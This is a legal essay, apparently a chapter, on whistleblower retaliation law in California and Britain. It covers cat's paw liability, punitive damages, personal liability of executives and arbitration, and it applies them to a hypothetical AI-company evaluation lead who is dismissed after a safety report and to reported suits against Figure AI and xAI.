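The rule is narrower than the one in *Staub*. Lord Wilson, who wrote the judgment, expected such cases to be uncommon and said courts should generally look only at the reason the decision-maker gave. Two later cases show how much this approach excludes.

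Ling Kong was head of financial audit at the London arm of Gulf International Bank. In October 2018 she warned that the bank was using a standard lending contract for deals it wasn't designed for. Jenny Harding, the head of legal, had overseen the contract's use. Harding walked out of a meeting with Kong, slammed the door and complained to colleagues that Kong had questioned her integrity, though Kong had questioned only her legal awareness. Harding refused mediation, and in December the bank dismissed Kong.

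The tribunal found that Kong's warnings were part of the reason for Harding's complaints, but that the managers who decided on dismissal, including the chief executive, were reacting to the way Kong had criticised Harding. Harding had used the wrong word, but she was genuinely upset and had not invented a reason for dismissal, so the *Jhuti* test was not met. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld the result. Kong had dropped her *Jhuti* argument by then, so the appeal mainly concerned whether a tribunal could separate her conduct from her disclosure. Lady Justice Simler held that it could, though she thought employers would rarely succeed by pointing to the upset or criticism that comes with any whistleblowing. She added that Harding's motive did not count as the decision-makers' motive.

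Kong did win her claim for ordinary unfair dismissal. Her claim over Harding's treatment of her would also have succeeded if she had brought it in time. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank (UK) Ltd* (2023), the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw no arguable point of law.

*Henderson v GCRM Ltd* (2025) is more restrictive. Ann Henderson, an embryologist at a fertility clinic, had repeatedly reported staffing problems. Her line manager wanted her to leave and began disciplinary proceedings when she refused a settlement. A more senior manager, who had joined the group that month and did not know about her disclosures, took over the hearing and dismissed her. The tribunal found that the line manager had been a "key influence" on the decision and that her disclosures had motivated him.

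The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was not enough. Its president, Lord Fairley, said that *Jhuti* requires an element of dishonesty, such as manipulated evidence or a fictitious reason. If the line manager had started the process because of the disclosures but sincerely believed that Henderson had committed misconduct, his motive would not count as the company's reason for dismissing her. Lord Fairley sent the case back to the employment tribunal to decide whether there had been any manipulation.

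### How far should courts look behind the signature?

The best argument for considering motives other than the signatory's is that the company chooses who does each part of a dismissal. Scalia pointed out in *Staub* that an employer could otherwise isolate a personnel official from the supervisors, give that official the power to dismiss, and ask only for a review of the employee's file. The supervisors could fill the file with accusations, and the company would be safe because the official did not know why they had written them. Large AI companies have human resources departments that could easily work this way, and the less the department knew about a safety dispute, the better the company's defence would be.

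Justice Alito agreed that Staub should win but thought the rule was too broad. In his view, only the decision-maker's motive counts. If a manager rubber-stamps a recommendation, the company has delegated the decision to the person who made the recommendation, and that person's motive counts. But if the manager hears that the accusations may be tainted, investigates reasonably and finds no good reason to doubt them, the company has done all that could be expected. He compared the biased supervisor to a witness in court, because a judge who believes a witness still decides the case. Scalia replied that the supervisor, unlike a witness, is the company's agent and uses authority the company gave him.

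*Staub* prevents one hostile remark from tainting every later decision about a worker. Suppose the vice president calls the evaluation lead a troublemaker at lunch, and a year later another department catches her selling company data. Treating her dismissal as retaliation would be absurd, and *Staub* rules it out because the remark was not meant to get her dismissed and had no close connection with her dismissal. *Reeves* also requires the motive to have made a difference. Alito's concern is more persuasive when the company has investigated carefully and made an honest mistake, but even then the worker has lost her job because an executive used the company's procedures against her.

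British judges have another reason to be cautious about attributing one manager's motive to another. A worker can sue individual colleagues for mistreating her over a disclosure, so an innocent manager could become personally liable without limit. That risk is a good reason to protect the innocent manager, as Lord Fairley did in *Henderson*, but it does little to justify protecting the company, which employs both managers.

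The requirement of dishonesty leaves a gap in British employees' protection. A vice president who resents an evaluation lead's safety report could search for her genuine mistakes and report them accurately, while ignoring worse ones by people he likes. He has told no lies, and the chief executive may dismiss her without suspecting his motive. A tribunal might regard a very selective account as manipulation, since Lord Fairley's test includes a "distorted" picture of the facts. If not, she would have to rely on ordinary unfair dismissal or sue over the vice president's conduct before the dismissal. In California she could argue directly that his motive contributed to her dismissal.

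### Four versions of the worked example

In all four hypothetical versions, the law protected the evaluation lead's report, and she was an employee in either California or London. The versions differ in who decided to dismiss her and what they knew.

#### The chief executive decides alone

If a chief executive reads an employee's report about a failed test and dismisses her without asking anyone's advice, the same person has the formal power, the knowledge and the motive. Neither side then needs the cat's paw theory.

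In California, the employee's report only needs to have contributed to the decision, whereas for automatic unfair dismissal in London it must have been the main reason. If a chief executive dismissed someone mostly out of anger about missed deadlines and partly because of the report, the company could therefore lose the case in California but not in London.

The company might also say that the chief executive objected to her tone. If she had written in her email that the vice president was ignorant of the company's safety policy, a British tribunal could treat the insult as a separate reason for the dismissal, as in *Kong*. A Californian company could try the same argument, but it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the insult alone.

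Her claim would be much weaker in both places if the chief executive had acted alone without knowing or suspecting that she had reported anything. No hostile manager would have influenced the decision, and the defence of ignorance would work.

#### The vice president supplies a false file

The vice president, furious about the report, invents missed deadlines and rewrites the employee's performance reviews. The chief executive knows nothing about the failed test, believes the file and signs the dismissal.

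This is close to *Staub*. The vice president acted because of the report, wanted her dismissed and caused the dismissal, so the company would probably lose in the United States. *Reeves* leads to the same result in California, where the chief executive's honesty would not amount to independent action. If human resources checked only that the paperwork was complete, its review would not help the company either.

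She would probably also win in London, because the facts closely resemble *Jhuti*. The vice president was above her in the hierarchy and hid his real reason behind an invented one. But she would need to prove that he made it up, and messages showing when he changed the reviews could decide the case.

#### Human resources finds real misconduct

The vice president complains to human resources that the evaluation lead is careless with data. An investigator who does not report to him collects the access logs, hears her side and finds that she copied confidential customer records to a personal account. The chief executive dismisses her for that.

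Under *Staub*, the company would have a good defence if the copying justified the dismissal apart from the vice president's accusations. A jury in California might still find that his complaint contributed to her dismissal, because it started the investigation. The company would then need the same-decision defence, and would probably succeed if it could show that it had dismissed other people for similar copying. Its case would be weaker if the vice president had chosen the witnesses or suggested the punishment.

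A British company would very likely defeat the automatic unfair dismissal claim. Under *Henderson*, a manager's motive for starting a disciplinary process is separate from the reason for the dismissal, and here the misconduct was real. The employee could still argue that dismissal was too harsh, or that the vice president's complaint was itself unlawful retaliation. The result could be different if the investigator had distorted the evidence because of her report, since a British tribunal can sometimes attribute an investigator's motive to the company.

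#### The board ratifies the dismissal

The chief executive relies on the vice president's false file and signs the evaluation lead's dismissal. The evaluation lead appeals to the board. She sends the directors her original report, along with messages in which the vice president complains about it, but they uphold the dismissal.

The board ratifies the dismissal by upholding it. In an American court, this adds little to her claim for lost pay, because the dismissal had already taken effect and the vice president's motive already counted. The vote is more useful as evidence, because directors who saw the messages and still upheld the dismissal cannot easily say that the company disapproved of retaliation. Their knowledge could also matter when she seeks punitive damages.

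Ratifying the decision does not prove that the directors shared the vice president's motive. They might have known about the report and sincerely believed that the employee was bad at her job. If she were suing a city under section 1983, that belief could defeat an argument based on ratification, because *Praprotnik* requires approval of the basis for the decision as well as the decision itself. But it would not protect a private employer. Buck also stood by her decision after Staub told her that the warning was false, and the hospital did not escape liability on that ground.

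In London the false file would still bring the case within *Jhuti*. If the company's rules required the board to approve the dismissal, the directors would be the final decision-makers and their own reasons would matter directly. In *Nicol v World Travel and Tourism Council* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a decision-maker must know at least something about what the worker disclosed, not just that she made a disclosure. Directors who had her report in front of them would meet that condition. Their failure to investigate credible evidence of a false file would also support a claim for ordinary unfair dismissal.

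### Gruendel's claim against Figure AI

A company cannot always defend itself by showing that the person who signed off on a dismissal had no retaliatory motive. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots for homes and workplaces. He sued the company in federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

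Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He says one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI* reports his lawyer's claim that Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after he made a safety complaint to the two men.

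Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure had asked Gruendel to prepare a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors. Gruendel told executives not to weaken it. He alleges that they "gutted" the plan in the same month that Figure closed a large funding round, and he thinks this could have misled those who invested.

Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. It has promised to discredit them in court. No court appears to have ruled on whether the company retaliated.

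Gruendel says the executives he warned were responsible for his dismissal. If Adcock made the decision, Gruendel can rely on what Adcock knew and wanted. If Edelberg recommended the dismissal and Adcock approved it, which of them made the final decision may hardly matter, because Gruendel says he had warned both. Figure could still argue that someone else decided independently, and Gruendel would then have to show that Adcock or Edelberg had influenced that person.

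Proof that Adcock knew about the warnings would not prove that he dismissed Gruendel because of them, since an employee who makes a safety complaint may also be performing badly. Gruendel's performance reviews from before the complaint would therefore be important evidence, along with any messages between Adcock and Edelberg in the days after it.

Figure's explanation may also weaken its defence. Gruendel says the company first attributed his dismissal to a vague change in business direction, but it now says he performed poorly. Both explanations could be true if, for example, Figure wanted a different kind of safety programme and thought he could not run it. But a jury could reasonably ask why the company did not mention his performance when it dismissed him.

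## Punitive damages, criminal penalties and the executive's personal liability

An executive's rank rarely affects whether the company owes ordinary damages, but it matters when the worker asks for punitive damages. In 1896 the California Supreme Court wrote that making an employer pay punitive damages for an employee's wrongdoing would "punish a man for that of which he is not guilty". California therefore requires proof that somebody near the top of the company was at fault.

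### California's rule for punishing a company

Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a worker seeking punitive damages must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Malice means conduct intended to injure her, or despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of her rights or safety. Oppression means despicable conduct that subjects her to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of her rights.

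Subdivision (b), reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294*, adds a condition when the defendant is a corporation. An officer, director or managing agent must have done one of three things:

- acted with oppression, fraud or malice;
- authorised or ratified such conduct by another employee;
- known in advance that the employee was unfit, and employed him in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety.

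Retaliation does not automatically meet this standard. A jury awarded a former Dignity Health pharmacist $1 million in compensation for retaliation and wrongful discharge, plus $2.4 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $1 million, and the appeals court then removed them for lack of evidence, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal reverses $1 million punitive damages award* (2023).

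A vice president who dismisses an evaluator because he wrongly thinks her report broke company rules may have retaliated without malice. A jury has much better reason to find malice if he invents missed deadlines to get rid of her.

### *White v. Ultramar* and the managing agent

The statute does not define "managing agent", but the California Supreme Court defined the term in *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999), a retaliation case.

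Thomas White was an assistant manager at one of Ultramar's convenience stores. The company had dismissed his former manager, and White agreed to testify at the man's hearing for unemployment benefits. On the morning of the hearing, White took a soda from the store in a company cup without paying, which two previous managers had told him was fine. Lorraine Salla, the zone manager, also testified. White says she told him afterwards that he knew better than to do something like that against her. She dismissed him and said it was for stealing the soda. The store's cameras were supposed to record all day, but the tape was missing several minutes, including when he took the drink. The jury awarded White $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

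The Court of Appeal upheld the punitive award because Salla had the power to dismiss White. The California Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because almost every manager who retaliates has power over the worker, so companies would face punitive damages in most employment cases under that test. The court held that a managing agent must have substantial discretionary authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy.

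Salla met that test anyway. She managed eight stores and at least 65 employees, and her superiors had left most or all of the responsibility for those stores to her. She had consulted human resources before the dismissal, but the court found that she could have acted alone, although that authority would not have been enough by itself to make her a managing agent. Justice Mosk agreed with the result but thought Salla needed approval from two other managers to dismiss anyone. He considered her a managing agent even without the final say, because she had in effect created a local policy of punishing employees who testified.

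This test resembles the rule for suing cities under section 1983, but it is easier to meet. Salla did not set company-wide policy on dismissals, but the court thought it was enough that she ran a significant part of Ultramar's business.

### *Roby v. McKesson*

Ten years later the court made the test stricter. Charlene Roby had worked for McKesson, a drug distributor, for 25 years when it dismissed her in 2000 for absences, most of them related to her panic attacks. *Roby v. McKesson Corp.* (2009) describes how her supervisor, Karen Schoener, called her "disgusting" and belittled her in front of colleagues. A jury awarded Roby about $3.5 million in compensation from McKesson and $15 million in punitive damages.

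Schoener supervised four of McKesson's more than 20,000 employees, and the court held that she was not a managing agent. It explained that "corporate policy" in *White* meant formal policies that affect a substantial portion of the company and are likely to come to its leaders' attention. McKesson still had to pay some punitive damages. It had adopted a strict attendance policy that made no allowance for people with conditions like Roby's, and middle managers had done nothing after she told them about the harassment. McKesson did not dispute that at least one of those managers was a managing agent.

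The California Supreme Court reduced the punitive damages to $1,905,000, the same amount as Roby's final compensation. The court thought McKesson's own conduct was at the low end of what deserves punishment. Her compensation also included $1.3 million for distress, which may already have reflected the jury's anger. Justice Werdegar would have allowed twice as much in punitive damages. She thought the evidence could show that McKesson's managers had been wilfully blind to Roby's rights, and that a company that large might need a larger penalty to deter it.

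Salla would probably fail the test in *Roby*, since she wrote no formal policies and eight shops were a small part of Ultramar's business. But *Roby* did not overrule *White*, and courts have not always applied the stricter wording. Horvitz & Levy describe a later ruling that a regional manager in charge of about 25 stores could be a managing agent, and find it curious that the court never cited *Roby*.

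### How large an award can be

California has no statutory cap on punitive damages for retaliation under section 1102.5 or for wrongful discharge, according to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages in employment*. The main limit is the U.S. Constitution's ban on grossly excessive awards. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. The Court said that punitive damages of less than ten times the compensation are more likely to be constitutional, but that when the compensation is substantial, punitive damages equal to it may be the maximum.

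The punitive damages in *White* were about seven times the compensation, although the California Supreme Court did not review the amount. A more recent case shows what conduct can justify a high ratio under section 1102.5. Alki David, the principal of Alki David Productions, fired vice president of operations Karl Zirpel for allegedly disclosing safety violations, according to Proskauer's *Zirpel v. Alki David Prods., Inc.* (2023). The jury awarded Zirpel just over $1 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment. LCW's *Employee wins $7M on claims that he was fired* reports that David had screamed obscenities at Zirpel in front of colleagues, used a slur about his sexual orientation, and stood so close that spittle flew into his face.

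Steven Babyak said Cardiovascular Systems had fired him for reporting unlawful activity. In 2017 a Los Angeles jury awarded him $2.7 million in lost wages and $22.4 million in punitive damages, according to Proskauer's *Extra-Large California Jury Verdicts in Employment Cases* (2025). Judges can reduce such verdicts, as they did in *Roby*.

An AI executive who dismisses a researcher politely through human resources gives a jury much less to punish than David did. High pay in the industry may also keep the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages down, because a court is more likely to limit the two to equal amounts when the award for lost earnings is large. If a researcher receives $2 million in compensatory damages, another $2 million in punitive damages would make little difference to a company worth hundreds of billions. Under *Roby*, a court can consider the company's wealth but cannot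 use it to justify an award that would otherwise be unconstitutional.

### A chief executive, a vice president and a team lead

Suppose the evaluation lead in the worked example can prove malice. Whether the company must pay punitive damages then depends on who was malicious.

A chief executive is an officer, so his own malice is enough. It makes no difference whether the board knew about the dismissal.

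A research vice president's position is less certain. If the board has formally appointed him a corporate officer, the statute arguably covers him on that ground alone. Otherwise a court would look at what he decides. He is probably a managing agent if he sets the safety limits for every model or decides when the company will release one. He may not be one if he manages fifty researchers under rules others wrote. Devin Kim's claim for punitive damages against xAI, reported in eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, may similarly depend on how much company policy Jimmy Ba controlled.

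A team lead with four subordinates looks much like Schoener. But small teams at AI companies can have great influence, and job titles do not determine who is a managing agent. In a 1979 insurance case, the California Supreme Court warned that a company should not escape punitive damages by giving crucial policy decisions to someone with a nonmanagerial title. A team lead who writes the company's rules for testing dangerous capabilities could therefore be a managing agent.

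In the version of the example where the chief executive signs without knowing about the failed test, his ignorance may affect whether the company owes punitive damages. If the vice president who supplied the false file is a managing agent, the company is liable for punitive damages for the vice president's own malice. If a team lead supplied it, the company will probably owe only ordinary damages. Horvitz & Levy describe a case in which a managing agent named Boland made the final decision to dismiss an employee on his subordinates' recommendation. The Court of Appeal overturned the punitive damages because no evidence showed that Boland knew of any malicious conduct by them. A company can therefore be liable for a dismissal under the cat's paw theory without owing punitive damages.

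Ratification likewise requires that a senior manager know what was outrageous about the conduct he approves. A worker who suspects retaliation therefore has good reason to tell a senior executive in writing, with evidence, while the company can still reverse the dismissal. If the executive does nothing, he will find it harder to claim later that he didn't know.

### The good-faith defence in *Kolstad*

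Federal discrimination law exposes companies to punitive damages for the acts of more junior managers, but it also gives companies a defence. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that a worker seeking punitive damages must prove malice or reckless indifference to her federal rights, but not "egregious" misconduct. By five votes to four, it held that a company does not have to pay punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if it was contrary to the company's good-faith efforts to prevent it (both votes are in Crowell's *Supreme Court Eases Standard For Recovery Of Punitive Damages Under Title VII* (1999)). The defence is meant to encourage prevention, because a company has less reason to train and supervise its managers if it faces the same punishment whether or not it does so.

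The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon applied that ruling in *Deffenbaugh-Williams v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (1999). Dale Gipson, a district manager who ran the shoe and jewellery departments in six Wal-Mart stores, dismissed Julie Deffenbaugh-Williams on fabricated grounds. A jury found that the real reason was her relationship with a black man. The court found enough evidence that Gipson was a manager for this purpose, although he was far from the top of the company. Wal-Mart had put up signs encouraging employees to take grievances to higher management, but when Deffenbaugh-Williams did so, a regional manager promised to "check into it" and never got back to her. The court restored her punitive damages but reduced them from $100,000 to $75,000.

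The defence will rarely work when the wrongdoer heads the company. A company shows good faith through what its leaders do, and a chief executive who dismisses someone for a protected complaint has disregarded the policy the company wants to rely on. In *Passantino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2000), a retaliation case, the Ninth Circuit held that the defence is unavailable if the wrongdoer is senior enough to be the company's proxy. A company might have a better argument if independent directors had learned of the dismissal within days, reinstated the worker and disciplined the chief executive, but few boards act that quickly against a chief executive.

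*Kolstad* has limited direct use in AI safety cases. It interpreted a discrimination statute that does not cover safety reports, Sarbanes-Oxley does not provide for punitive damages, and California has not clearly adopted the defence. The majority in *White* cited *Kolstad* when it warned that too broad a definition of managing agent might discourage companies from enforcing their anti-retaliation policies. Mosk replied that a company should not be able to protect itself with a "pro forma official policy" while its managers do as they please.

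Although section 3294 does not mention good-faith efforts, a serious compliance programme can help a California company show that no senior manager approved of what a subordinate did. If the chief executive was himself malicious, the programme will probably affect only the size of the award.

### Criminal penalties

Retaliation can also be a crime. Section 1103 of the California Labor Code makes it a misdemeanour for an employer or any other person to violate the chapter that contains section 1102.5. An individual faces up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a corporation faces a fine of up to $5,000. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a different chapter, so section 1103 does not apply to them. A prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and could not rely on section 1102.6, which helps workers in civil cases.

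The federal offence is far more serious but much narrower. Under section 1513(e) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a person can go to prison for up to ten years. All of these conditions must hold:

- he knowingly did something harmful to another person, which can include interfering with her job;
- he intended to retaliate;
- she had given truthful information to a law enforcement officer;
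- the information concerned a federal crime, or a possible one.

Gitau and colleagues point out that most whistleblowers do not meet these conditions, and say that reports to Congress or an attorney general do not count. This is certainly true of a state attorney general, because the statute covers only reports to federal officers. An executive who dismisses the evaluation lead for her email to the vice president has not committed this crime, but he might have if he had dismissed her for telling the FBI that the company was defrauding investors.

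An employee's rank matters less for a company's federal criminal liability than for punitive damages in California. A federal court can convict a company because of a junior manager's crime, so a prosecutor does not need to show that the manager was a managing agent.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no criminal penalties. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add up to a year in prison for individuals who deliberately retaliate, and up to five if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. They expect few prosecutions, but think executives would behave differently if the risk were personal. That seems plausible, though five years in prison would be a severe punishment for a dismissal when it is unclear which AI dangers the bill covers.

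### Suing the executive in the United States

Only some statutes let a worker sue the executive who dismissed her as well as the company. Sarbanes-Oxley generally does, because it expressly prohibits retaliation by a listed company's officers, employees and agents. In 2015 a federal judge in northern California accepted such a claim from Sanford Wadler, the former general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, who had sued both the company and its chief executive. A court may dismiss the claim against an executive if the worker did not name him in her complaint to OSHA.

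A dismissed employee generally cannot sue the executive who fired her for wrongful discharge in California, because *Miklosy* held that only an employer can commit that tort. Roby's wrongful discharge claim was likewise against McKesson alone. Her supervisor, Schoener, was personally liable only for harassing her over her medical condition. Schoener owed $500,000 in compensation, for which McKesson was also liable, and $3,000 in punitive damages. A safety whistleblower could not use the same law unless her manager had harassed her over something like her race, sex or disability.

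Lawyers disagree about whether section 1102.5 makes executives personally liable. Since 2014 it has prohibited retaliation by an employer "or any person acting on behalf of the employer", which could mean that the person is liable as well. Section 1103 supports that reading because it allows individuals to be jailed. But the phrase may only explain whose acts make the employer liable, and section 1102.6 puts the burden of the same-decision defence on "the employer" alone. Most federal trial judges who have considered the question have rejected personal liability, but the California Supreme Court has not decided it.

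The dispute can affect where a case is heard. A company sued in a California court can often move the case to federal court if no defendant is from the same state as the worker. A worker who lives in California can prevent this by also suing a manager who lives there, if she has an arguable claim against him.

If a court allows a claim against an executive, his rank does not matter for punitive damages. California's standard jury instruction, in California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *California Jury Instruction CACI 3947 Punitive Damages*, requires proof only that he personally acted with malice, oppression or fraud. A team lead could therefore owe punitive damages even if his employer does not.

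### *Timis v Osipov* and *Rice v Wicked Vision*

British tribunals have been more willing to make individuals pay. An employment tribunal found that International Petroleum, an oil and gas company, had dismissed its chief executive, Alexander Osipov, for making protected disclosures, and that two directors, Frank Timis and Anthony Sage, were responsible for the dismissal. It held the two men liable, together with the company, for more than £1.7 million.

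In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the directors argued that section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which covers detriments, excludes any detriment that amounts to dismissal. The Court of Appeal held that it excludes only a claim against the employer for the employer's own act of dismissal. Under the ruling, as quoted in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Miss G Treadwell v Barton Turns Development Ltd* (2024), an employee can sue a colleague for "being a party to the decision to dismiss" and can hold the employer vicariously liable for what the colleague did. The claim against the colleague is especially valuable to a worker whose company has run out of money.

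The ruling also gives employees a second way to sue the company, with section 47B's easier test of causation. Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing* explains that a tribunal can compensate an employee for injury to feelings in a detriment claim, but not in an unfair dismissal claim.

Ian Rice tried to use this route against Wicked Vision, where he was head of UK sales. The company dismissed him in February 2021, saying he was redundant. Rice said the real reason was his protected disclosures. According to Seery (2025), in *Ian Rice v Wicked Vision Limited*, Rice first claimed automatically unfair dismissal, then asked to add a claim that the company was vicariously liable for what its owner, Mr Strang, had done to him.

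The Court of Appeal allowed the claim in November 2025, together with a similar one by Gail Treadwell against Barton Turns, but only because *Osipov* bound it. Lady Justice Laing thought *Osipov* was wrong and that a dismissal cannot be a detriment under section 47B, as Ion (2025) explains in *Rice v Wicked Vision*. The court also found it artificial to separate a company's dismissal of an employee from the acts of the people who carried it out, according to Hogan Lovells' *Yes, but UK Court of Appeal rules on whistleblowing detriment*. An employee can fail to prove that her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, then win compensation for the same dismissal under an easier test by naming the manager responsible, which is odd.

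But Laing's reading would seem to protect executives from personal liability for dismissing a whistleblower, while leaving them liable for cutting her bonus the week before. Parliament could remove this inconsistency by applying the easier test to dismissals as well.

Both employers appealed to the UK Supreme Court. In April, *Recent developments in whistleblowing* (Bowers, 2026) reported that the court would hear the case soon. If the court agrees with Laing, a worker in the evaluation lead's position in London could still sue the vice president for mistreating her before the dismissal, but probably not for the dismissal itself.

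### Indemnities and insurance

An executive who loses in court may not have to pay personally. Companies commonly promise to indemnify their senior staff by covering their legal costs and any damages they owe. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows this if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was acting in the company's interests, or at least not against them. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

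An executive who invented a performance record to get rid of a whistleblower would struggle to show good faith. But the company often pays his lawyers during the case, on his promise to repay the money if he turns out not to be entitled to it. Most cases also settle before a court rules on his motives. The company can then pay the whole settlement, so he may pay nothing himself.

Insurance can shift the cost again, from the company to an insurer. Employment practices policies typically cover claims of retaliation, and directors' and officers' policies may cover an executive who is personally sued by a worker. But California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for losses that the insured caused wilfully, and the state's courts do not allow insurance against punitive damages. Insurers can still pay for lawyers, and usually for settlements.

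British companies may likewise insure their directors and indemnify them against claims by outsiders, including employees. They may not pay a director's criminal fines.

Gitau and colleagues argue that deterrence is weaker when a wealthy company pays for a wrong that an individual committed. The same problem arises when the company indemnifies an executive for claims against him personally. A board could reduce the problem by refusing to indemnify an executive once an independent investigation has found that he retaliated, or by taking back part of his bonus, if his contract permits it.

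## Arbitration, confidentiality agreements and equity

A dismissed employee with a strong claim may never get it before a judge or jury, because her employment contract requires private arbitration. A confidentiality agreement may deter employees from reporting at all. If an employee's wealth is mostly in company shares, the company may also be able to make her silence a condition of keeping or selling them.

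### How an arbitration clause works

Employers usually put the arbitration clause in the offer letter or accompanying documents. Structure Therapeutics, a drug developer, required its finance chief, Ding Ding, to resolve all employment disputes "by final, binding and confidential arbitration" at JAMS, a private arbitration firm. If an employee sues anyway, the company asks the judge to send the case to arbitration. The judge usually has to agree, because the Federal Arbitration Act makes such agreements "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" unless a ground such as fraud would undo any contract.

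Some contracts let the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit left that decision to an arbitrator in a software saleswoman's bias case, although another clause in her contract mentioned court action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Software Maker Appeal Gets Bias Row Sent to Arbitration* (2026).

The arbitrator, often a retired judge, hears witnesses and can order the company to pay. The California Supreme Court held in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000) that arbitration of important statutory rights must offer a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and every remedy a court could award. A whistleblower can therefore win even punitive damages in arbitration, but she has no jury, and the public may never learn what the witnesses said.

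She also has little chance of a successful appeal. A court can overturn an award for corruption or bias, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the law. In May 2026, a former Tesla employee who had lost a race discrimination arbitration failed to meet this "high bar" (Berg, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration*).

Arbitrators' decisions also do little to settle the law for anyone else. Proskauer's *Courts Must Evaluate Enforceability of Arbitration Agreements Individually* describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that employees of a nursing company could not avoid their arbitration agreements by relying on arbitrators' decisions in their colleagues' cases. If an arbitrator decides that a product engineer is a "covered employee" under SB 53, the next engineer may have to argue the point from the beginning.

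Disputes over arbitration fees can delay a case before it starts. Most Twitter employees had agreed to arbitrate at JAMS, whose rules require employers that impose such agreements to pay the initial fees, according to Claims Journal (2025). After Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X, seven dismissed workers accused it of trying to derail their cases and asked a court to make it pay the fees. Reuters' *Musk's X Corp wins spat with former employees over arbitration fees* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court refused, because it was up to the arbitration firm to decide whether X should pay the fees or could split them with the workers.

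California passed a law to stop employers from requiring arbitration as a condition of employment, but the Ninth Circuit blocked it in 2023. Critics think arbitration favours employers and discourages claims, while business groups call it cheaper and more efficient for both sides (Insurance Journal, 2023). The business groups' argument is stronger for an employee with a small claim over unpaid wages than for a safety whistleblower, whose evidence may concern a danger to people outside the company.

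### Which whistleblower claims can stay in court

Whether an arbitration clause applies depends mainly on the statute she uses.

| Claim | Can a clause signed beforehand force it into arbitration? |
|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No |
| Dodd-Frank retaliation | Generally yes |
| False Claims Act retaliation | Generally yes |
| Federal contractor statutes | Unsettled, but a federal appeals court has held that it can |
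| Section 1102.5, SB 53 and California's public-policy tort | Generally yes |
| New York's section 740 | Generally yes |

Congress added the ban on forced arbitration to Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, through the Dodd-Frank Act. Dodd-Frank's own section on retaliation against people who report to the SEC has no such ban, and federal appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia have sent claims under that section to arbitration. The contractor statutes prohibit agreements that waive an employee's "rights and remedies", but the Fifth Circuit held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) that this wording did not prevent arbitration. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban forced arbitration of claims brought under it.

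The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements, so California's legislature cannot copy the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on pre-dispute arbitration agreements into section 1102.5. The best claim for a California employee who reports an AI safety concern may therefore be the easiest one to keep out of court. Devin Kim's claims against xAI rest mainly on California law, so if he signed an arbitration agreement, the company could ask the court to enforce it.

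A single dismissal can also lead to proceedings in both court and arbitration. Suppose Anthropic dismisses an evaluator for reporting that the company misled shareholders and broke its published safety framework. She can take her Sarbanes-Oxley claim to federal court, but an arbitration clause could send her section 1102.5 claim to arbitration. The Supreme Court held in *Dean Witter Reynolds v. Byrd* (1985) that courts must enforce arbitration agreements even when this splits a dispute.

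An arbitration clause does not bind government agencies that never agreed to it. California's Labor Commissioner brought the *Kolla's* case over the bartender's dismissal and could sue an AI company in the same way, but an employee cannot make the commissioner take her case.

European law restricts employers more. The Whistleblower Directive expressly bars them from using an arbitration agreement to limit the rights it creates. In Britain, an employee generally cannot sign away the right to go to an employment tribunal except in a regulated settlement.

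### Eight SpaceX engineers

Eight engineers whom SpaceX fired in 2022 have kept their case in court, although they had all signed arbitration agreements. That June, they circulated an open letter to management that called Musk's behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". They objected to his sexual posts on Twitter and asked the company to distance itself from the posts and enforce its harassment policy. SpaceX fired four of them the next day and the other four within weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*.

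The engineers sued SpaceX and Musk in 2024, alleging that he "personally ordered" the dismissals. SpaceX denies the allegations, according to UNN's *Harassment, sexist remarks and unlawful dismissal* (2026). SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff at the time that the letter had made employees feel uncomfortable and bullied.

If Musk did order the dismissals, there will be little argument over whose motive counts, and proof that he acted with malice could also support punitive damages. SpaceX told the first four employees that it was dismissing them for helping to write and distribute the letter, so causation is unusually easy to prove and the main dispute is whether the law protected what they wrote.

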